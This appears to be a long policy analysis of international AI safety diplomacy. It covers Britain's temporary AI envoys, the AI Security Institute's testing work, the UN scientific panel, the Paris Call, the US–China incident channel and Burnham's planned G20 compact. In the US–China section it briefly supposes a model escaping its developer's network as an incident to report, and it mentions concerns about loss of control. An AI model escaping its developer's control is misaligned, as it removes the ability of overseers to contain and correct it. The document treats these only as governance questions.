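When Clifford had two days left in the job, the MP Aaron Bell asked him whether Jonathan Black, the other representative, would stay on for the next summits. Clifford said he believed Black was returning to his fellowship at Oxford, and described them both as "hauled in from outside". Bell suggested that with a summit every six months, it might make sense for someone to do the job permanently. Clifford left that question to the department.

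Mian said Britain had needed to "lean into it very hard" in 2023 because it was the host and nobody had brought governments together on these issues before. The next two summits would still be a lot of work, but the task would be different because other countries would host them. The department was considering what staff it needed and had not decided who would lead them. When Bell asked whether the technology secretary would attend, Mian said ministers would decide.

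Clifford then made a better case against a permanent post than Mian had. He said, admitting to "a tiny bit of bias", that ten weeks of dealing with other countries had probably given Britain the best-qualified civil servants in the world on the international side of AI. If he was right, the department's own staff had already learned much of what the government had looked for outside the civil service.

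Mian's distinction between hosting a summit and attending one is sensible, but it left nobody with the job of asking the other 27 governments what they had done since Bletchley. A permanent representative could have pressed the French organisers to take up the thresholds in 2025. This might not have worked, because Macron had his own reasons to play down safety.

Britain let the post lapse. Ministers represented the country in Seoul, and the AI Safety Institute took on technical work with other countries. Clifford returned to government in a different role, concerned with the use of AI at home. In January 2025 Feryal Clark, a minister, told Parliament that he was now the prime minister's unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser and had agreed with the department's top official how to handle his outside interests. Jade Leung, a later AI adviser to the prime minister, was the institute's chief technology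 officer when she was chosen, according to the UK government.

In July 2026 the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a seat at the Cabinet table for the new government's AI minister and a taskforce under Lord Vallance. Britain still uses envoys in other areas, and has appointed them for trade and climate security this year. Either ministers judged that AI did not need one after Bletchley, or nobody made a decision.

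### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, and Sunak's government launched it at the time of the Bletchley summit. Mian gave MPs three reasons for it. Companies racing to release products may test too little, and they should not be "marking their own homework" anyway. He also thought the science of testing was so new that public money could do a lot to advance it. The institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and the government had promised to continue funding it at that level until the end of the decade.

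The Labour MP Dawn Butler asked twice whether the institute was properly up and running. Mian first said that in many ways it was, then conceded that he would not call it fully operational. Other scientists had not yet reviewed much of its early work. But recruitment had gone better than the department feared, because people in universities and AI companies wanted to join.

Three years later, the AI Security Institute can do things that no envoy could. It reports on its website that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well in its cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download these two models, so the institute could measure Chinese progress without asking China for anything. Negotiators need that kind of figure because a deal that covers only American companies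 is less useful if companies elsewhere are a few months behind.

The institute needs permission to test closed models. Its access was interrupted in September 2026, when Washington asked American companies to hold back their newest models, and resumed only after talks that involved more than the institute. On 12 October a British minister confirmed that the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute's staff can explain what Britain loses without access, but persuading the White House to change its position is a job for a minister, an ambassador or an envoy.

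Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that the institute kept Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, but that its position was delicate as calls for regulation grew louder. A law could give it the right to test AI models, but companies that now co-operate voluntarily might then share only what the law required.

Money is less of a problem for the institute, which the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included a new laboratory for AI and biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. So public institutions can also come to depend on companies they may need to criticise, even if none of their staff own shares in those companies.

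On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Its staff believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham could not have made the technical assessment himself, and the institute's staff had no authority to propose such an agreement to other governments.

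### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

A year after the network of AI safety institutes first met, its members gathered in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also made Britain its co-ordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

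Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the network's new name reflected a change of priorities. Britain's institute had replaced "safety" with "security" earlier that year. The network's members may have lowered their ambitions, or they may have found a more accurate description of their work.

The network's later work fits the second explanation better. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a group focused on the science of testing. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The new name may also make membership easier for governments that dislike talk of AI safety.

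Common methods matter because a test result from one country is of little use to another that measures differently. Scientists can work out how to measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but ministers have to decide the level of risk at which a company must stop. The network has nobody who can raise that decision with a reluctant president.

### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

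In a statement published by eTrade for all, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the creation of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all governments, as a significant step forward. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates in February 2026, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources*. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

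The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, according to the United Nations. That lets them speak more freely than an envoy. When the preliminary report came out in July, Bengio said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. An American or Chinese envoy could hardly say that about their own government. But governments don't have to act on the panel's findings, and Guterres could only urge them not to wait (UN News, 2026).

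The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions (United Nations, 2026). Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights. Guterres put more weight on safety, naming it as a priority along with red lines, capacity and transparency.

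That is a short record, with one preliminary report and one two-day meeting. The panel cannot test an unreleased model without a company's help, and the United States voted against the panel. The UN's main advantage is that, like the climate secretariat, it can schedule the next meeting without waiting for a country to volunteer as host. The panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

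### How a UN envoy's office became permanent

The UN has also turned an envoy's post into an institution. In June 2019 a panel of experts described what a technology envoy could do, such as spotting new problems early and helping UN bodies work together. Amandeep Singh Gill, who had been the panel's executive director and an Indian ambassador for disarmament, became the envoy in June 2022, according to UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*.

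The office depended on donations. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the Assembly's budget advisers, lists nine sources that gave about $5.3 million in less than four years. The European Union and an American charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, provided more than 60% of that money. Such an office can lose most of its income if two donors stop giving, and governments may suspect that donors influence its priorities.

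In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they asked Guterres to propose a permanent office built on the envoy's, including its tasks, staff and mandate renewal (United Nations, *Follow-up and review action 10*). Guterres asked for 16 posts. The budget advisers supported moving six existing posts from donations to the regular budget, but opposed creating ten new ones until the office had shown what it needed. The General Assembly decided on 24 December to set up the office, which opened on 1 January 2025 (UN ODET, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, 2025).

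| | Envoy's office, 2021 to 2024 | Permanent office, from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Appointment by the Secretary-General | General Assembly resolution |
| Money | About $5.3 million in donations | Secretary-General requested $2.7 million from the regular budget for 2025 |
| Staff | 11 positions, two of them vacant in November 2024 | 16 posts requested; budget advisers supported six |
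| Head | Gill, as envoy from June 2022 | Gill, as special envoy |
| Tasks | Advising UN leaders, speaking for digital co-operation, organising discussions | The same, plus co-ordinating UN bodies and following up the compact |

Critics asked whether the UN needed another body. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* argued for strengthening the Internet Governance Forum, an older UN meeting, and described information about the new office's mandate as "scattered and evasive" four months after the compact. The budget advisers had a similar worry and wanted a full map of who did what. UN officials had named a dozen bodies that already worked on digital technology and five groups that co-ordinated them.

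The officials replied that none of these had the mandate to co-ordinate all the others on the compact, and that small delegations would benefit from "a first port of call". That is a fair point for a country with two or three diplomats on the subject. But the office has to save them more time than it takes up, and UN ODET's *Who we are* describes its work so generally that this is hard to check.

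The conversion gave the office some protection from a change of leader. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and a new Secretary-General can replace Gill, but closing an office that the General Assembly created would be much harder than it was to close Center's office.

It took more than six years to get from the first announcement of an envoy to the permanent office. But by 2024 governments had seen the envoy's office at work and could judge whether to pay for it. The budget advisers' plan to keep the existing staff first and consider adding more later would also suit a national government unsure how much of an AI envoy's work will last. The UN office covers digital technology in general, so its survival is weak evidence on whether a permanent office would make AI safer.

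### Four designs and when to use them

| Design | Example | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envoy with an end date and a handover | Clifford and Black | A country is hosting a first meeting and has only months to prepare | Nobody takes over the promises |
| Permanent envoy | Philip Thigo in Kenya | The same few people must keep talking for years, or the country has no testing institute | The mandate drifts, or the next leader ends it |
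| Envoy inside a ministry | Seth Center | Negotiators have a steady flow of texts to draft on related subjects | The envoy is too junior, and a minister can abolish the post |
| Institution alone | AI Security Institute | Governments agree on the aim and the remaining work is technical | Staff cannot remove a political obstacle |

A temporary envoy suits a government that doesn't yet know what kind of agreement it will get, but the handover needs as much planning as the summit. Clifford left without a named successor. The government could have chosen an official in August to succeed him, and asked Clifford to work a few days a month until the Seoul summit. His shareholders might have tolerated that, and he could have introduced the official to the people he had met in Beijing.

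A permanent envoy makes sense when personal trust takes years to build, as it did between Todd Stern and Xie Zhenhua on climate. It also suits a country like Kenya, whose envoy's office qualifies it for a seat among the testing institutes. The envoy's mandate needs to expire unless the leader renews it, or the post may lose direction, as Anne Bouverot's did. Renewing it every two years would give parliament a regular chance to ask what the envoy had done.

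Putting an envoy inside a ministry gives them lawyers, drafters and embassies, and makes it less likely that two people will take conflicting positions in negotiations. The arrangement depends on the envoy having high rank, which Center lacked. An envoy can have both staff and access to the leader. Gill, for example, heads an office and reports directly to the Secretary-General.

An institution can work alone for long periods if nobody challenges the agreement behind it. If a government does challenge it, as the US government did in September 2026, the institution needs someone with political authority within days, so it would help to decide in advance who that will be.

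Setting the missing risk thresholds would take more than one of these designs. Scientists in the institutes' network could propose tests and possible limits, and an envoy could spend a year finding out which limits the main governments would accept. Once those governments had signed, the institutes could check new models against the limits. In 2024 nobody clearly had the envoy's role, because Clifford had left and Bouverot did not want more voluntary commitments on safety.

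## Are governments building AI safety coalitions in 2026 through envoys, ministers or leaders?

In autumn 2026, leaders and senior ministers led most of the visible efforts to build coalitions on AI safety. Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together for a declaration in Paris. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, negotiated with China. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised a "Manchester Compact" on AI for his country's G20 presidency. Macron has an AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, but the part she played is unclear.

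| Effort | Who led it | Who takes part | What they agreed or propose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Macron | Six to nine governments and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | Outside testing, ways to shut models down, alerts about incidents | Deadlines and common risk limits; the United States, China, Google and Meta |
| American and Chinese dialogue, September 2026 | Trump and Xi, after talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | The two governments | Meetings on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | A public definition of an incident |
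| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | Burnham | All G20 members, if they agree | Four guardrails | A text, and American support |

### The Paris Call

About 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, in Paris or by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed the declaration: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It names nine companies to Stanciuc's ten, omitting Sakana AI. The Dutch list of governments is probably more reliable because the Netherlands signed the declaration.

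The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and keep them in a shared public collection. The risks they named include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which the French organisers had left off the agenda of their summit 21 months earlier.

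Developers made the most concrete promises. They will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and build ways to shut a model down, even while they are training it or using it only inside the company. They will also support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Everyone saw value in sharing timely information about serious incidents and agreed to explore whether this needs a new mechanism.

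The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and that criticism is largely right. The text sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a company must stop, so it does not supply the thresholds that governments promised in Seoul and never delivered. The signatories also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but Britain, for one, has no dedicated AI law. Still, anyone can check in a year whether the public collection of test results exists.

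The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Bessent joined the discussion, so the Americans had at least heard the arguments before they stayed out. The Dutch list includes no Chinese companies. Only four of its nine governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are G20 members in their own right, so Burnham still has to persuade most of the G20.

Macron called the meeting, and the Élysée released its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening. The declaration does not mention Bouverot, but she may have helped draft it, since declarations seldom credit their drafters. Somebody had to agree the wording with several governments and companies beforehand, and she had spent more than two years meeting people like them. If she did help, Macron had sent her back to a subject she had once played down.

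France had not signed a similar call seven weeks earlier, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In that call, on 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries urged stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. Norway and Finland started it, and Germany, Canada and Ireland joined, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Norway, Finland and Canada then signed Macron's text as well. The two groups overlap enough to become one like-minded group, but nobody has the job of merging them. An envoy could do that better than a president, because it would take months of tedious negotiation over wording.

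### The American and Chinese dialogue

In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet late on a Friday, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

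Bessent had focused on creating the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before. Both he and his counterpart, He Lifeng, rank far above the officials who led the Geneva talks in 2024. As treasury secretary, Bessent deals with much more of the relationship with China than the Americans in Geneva did, so he, unlike them, could weigh an AI agreement against American trade aims.

The result suggests that a senior minister can achieve in a few days what two less senior officials could not, but the circumstances had also changed. By 2026 AI models were far more capable, and both presidents wanted something to announce at their summit. The agreement also required less of China than the Americans had wanted in Geneva, because a channel for incidents does not restrict research.

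When the White House announced the channel, it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. These are technical questions, such as whether the two governments should report a model that escapes its developer's network but does no damage, or a cyberattack by criminals using a model that anyone can download. Bessent runs the Treasury and cannot spend weeks on such details. The dialogue was due to meet by November, and the most useful thing it could produce is a definition of an incident. Writing one requires people who know the subject and will still be in their jobs in a few years.

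No other government takes part in the dialogue. But it makes Burnham's task a little easier, because Washington has itself agreed to discuss AI risks with China and can hardly object in principle to others doing the same.

### Burnham's compact

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham or his team. On 20 July Burnham appointed Kanishka Narayan as Britain's first AI minister with a seat in Cabinet. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that he has since admitted he needed persuading to create the job. Burnham also said it was "unthinkable" how much more important the issue had become during his four months in office, and colleagues who knew more about technology mocked the remark on WhatsApp.

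In September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. He pointed to Britain's ties with the United States and the EU and to its work with China, India and Brazil, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

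The plan became more definite on 30 November, when Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. He warned of AI systems that could improve themselves without human direction, and said he would put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
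- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Companies could start on the second and third guardrails now, since both concern what they disclose and whom they let in. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported. The fourth is so broad that every government will agree with it, and it will probably change little about what developers do.

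Several people and bodies now share the British work. Narayan is the minister. Lord Vallance, a former science minister, chairs an AI taskforce that reports to the prime minister and has taken over responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Burnham himself will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

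The announcement of 30 November mentioned no envoy or sherpa for AI. Britain will have a G20 sherpa anyway, but not one who works only on AI. Burnham has also abolished the technology department, whose staff did much of the work before Bletchley, and divided its responsibilities between a new business and science department, the culture department and a new office serving the prime minister and Cabinet. Officials with experience from 2023 may therefore be spread across all three, and someone will have to bring them back together.

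Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Brown had a large advantage because banks had already failed, so he did not have to convince anyone that the danger was real. Burnham can point to a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he says AI tools probably helped to carry out. That attack is serious, but it is much smaller than a world financial crisis and is little evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

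Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could bring major change if governments have prepared for it. It recommends drafting treaty frameworks in advance, with agreed "red lines", and giving AI security institutes a formal role in crisis response. On that view, a British draft would be worth writing even if some governments refuse to sign it in Manchester, because it would be ready if they changed their minds after an accident.

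### What the G20 has already agreed

Britain will take over the presidency of a G20 that recently backed a rather different approach to AI. In early September, under the American presidency, all its members endorsed principles that favour innovation, existing regulators, and rules aimed at demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) described this as a diplomatic win for the Trump administration. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that a White House official had said beforehand that Washington would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

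That week the G20 also published *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a text about productivity and industrial growth from a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The G20 (2026) says companies and research institutions support its objectives voluntarily. Burnham also uses the word "compact". This may be a coincidence, but it would help if he wanted to present his plan as the next step after the American one.

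The September principles allow more than they seem to. Independent experts can check a model without a new regulator, and Britain and several other G20 members already have institutes that do this. Companies can report incidents to existing cybersecurity agencies. Loss of control is a harder subject because an American negotiator could call it hypothetical.

Incidents are also the only subject that all three of the autumn's efforts share. The Paris signatories want a common way to classify them, the United States and China have agreed to a channel for them, and Burnham asks developers in his second guardrail to report them quickly. If Britain wants a first paragraph that Washington and Beijing could both accept, incidents are the obvious subject for it.

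In September, China backed the innovation ministers' statement, which covered AI, but accepted only part of a separate text from finance ministers because of its wording on trade imbalances and debt (MLex, *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade*, 2026). This suggests that Britain would be wise to keep the compact out of the main leaders' declaration, where a quarrel over trade could hold it up.

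### Who should do what before Manchester

The leaders' summit is due in Manchester in November 2027, about eleven months after Miami (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China. The table divides the work into eight steps, with a timetable that would fit the meetings already planned for 2027.

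| Step | When | Best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Settle Britain's own position and name one contact | By January | Prime minister |
| Find out what the White House could accept | January and February | Prime minister, then the AI minister |
| Find out what China could accept | January to April | Envoy |
| Propose tests and a definition of an incident | By May | AI Security Institute |
| Draft the text and trade changes | March to October | Envoy, working under the G20 sherpa |
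| Win promises from companies | April to September | AI minister, with the institute |
| Remove the last objections | October and November | Prime minister |
| Check what signatories do | From December 2027 | AI Security Institute and a named official |

Foreign officials could now reasonably contact Narayan, Vallance, the institute or Downing Street, and they may get different answers. Britain had the same problem in August 2023, when fewer bodies were involved. As a first step, which would cost almost nothing, Burnham can settle disagreements in the Cabinet committee he chairs and tell every G20 government whom to contact.

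He also has to decide what Britain itself will do. The government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight at home. This order makes some sense, because a British law written first might clash with whatever the G20 agreed. But Todd Stern's experience on climate suggests acting at home first, since the American power plant rule gave him something to offer. A published bill would do the same for British negotiators, even before Parliament passed it.

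An envoy would be a poor choice for the opening conversation with the United States. Trump has said publicly that he opposes limits on AI, and only another leader is likely to get him to reconsider. Burnham also needs to find out who speaks for the administration, because *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its AI policy while it was divided at home. Narayan could then deal with Bessent, who would be more likely to make time for a Cabinet minister than for an adviser he had never met.

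China is the strongest case for an envoy. Somebody would have to visit Beijing several times, mostly to listen but also to explain early drafts to officials, who would then need months to get them approved. Narayan has too much to do at home, and a visit by Burnham would attract attention in Washington before there was anything to agree on. The envoy could not offer China changes to American chip controls, but could offer it a real part in writing the standards. It would help to send someone who already knows the Chinese officials, which might mean asking Matt Clifford or Jonathan Black for introductions.

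The institute is the only British body that can judge whether a proposed test works. It also co-ordinates the international network of testing institutes, so it can quickly find out which methods others already use. China was not a founding member of that network, so British scientists would have to reach Chinese ones another way, perhaps through the UN's scientific panel. The British scientists could share general methods without revealing the secret questions they use to test for dangerous knowledge. The UN Dialogue in New York in May and the Geneva summit in June would give them two chances to hear objections before the text was nearly finished. Ministers would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

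Drafting will take the most time. A sherpa who also covers debt, trade and health cannot give a difficult AI text the attention it needs. An envoy with a small team of drafters could work on the compact full time, provided the envoy reports to the sherpa as well as to Burnham. Otherwise the envoy might offer a concession on AI that the sherpa was keeping for something else.

Burnham himself spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Calls like these show that the government is serious, but Narayan would have to get definite promises from the companies. Google is the most important target because it stayed out of the Paris Call and Hassabis's company has its headquarters in London. The institute should take part in the talks, since its staff can tell whether a promise of access would allow a proper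 test. An envoy from the AI industry might also help, but would bring the conflicts of interest that Jim Hagemann Snabe's appointment raised in Brussels.

Some objections will remain in October, and only leaders can remove those, as Barack Obama helped to do on climate by writing to Xi. By then, the envoy's job is to tell Burnham which sentence is in dispute and what the other side might accept in return.

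Governments have most often neglected the last step. Britain could name the responsible official before the summit and publish the date of a first review. South Korea, which co-hosted the 2024 AI summit, is due to chair the G20 in 2028 and would be a natural partner for that review.

The United States and China will quite likely both sign a general text by November 2027, since both signed the Delhi declaration and backed the September principles. They are unlikely to both sign a text that requires outside testing before release, unless the White House changes its policy or a serious accident forces it to. Burnham therefore has to decide by about the summer how much he would give up to get both signatures.

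Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should instead help countries other than the two AI superpowers to work together. The Paris signatories and the countries that joined Norway and Finland would be a good start. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), the British government already wanted to take international AI standards from the Paris meeting to the G20. Britain could negotiate a short text for everyone and a stricter one for those willing to sign it, much as it did with China and the testing plan at Bletchley. This time it would be sensible to explain the arrangement to the Chinese delegation and the press in advance.
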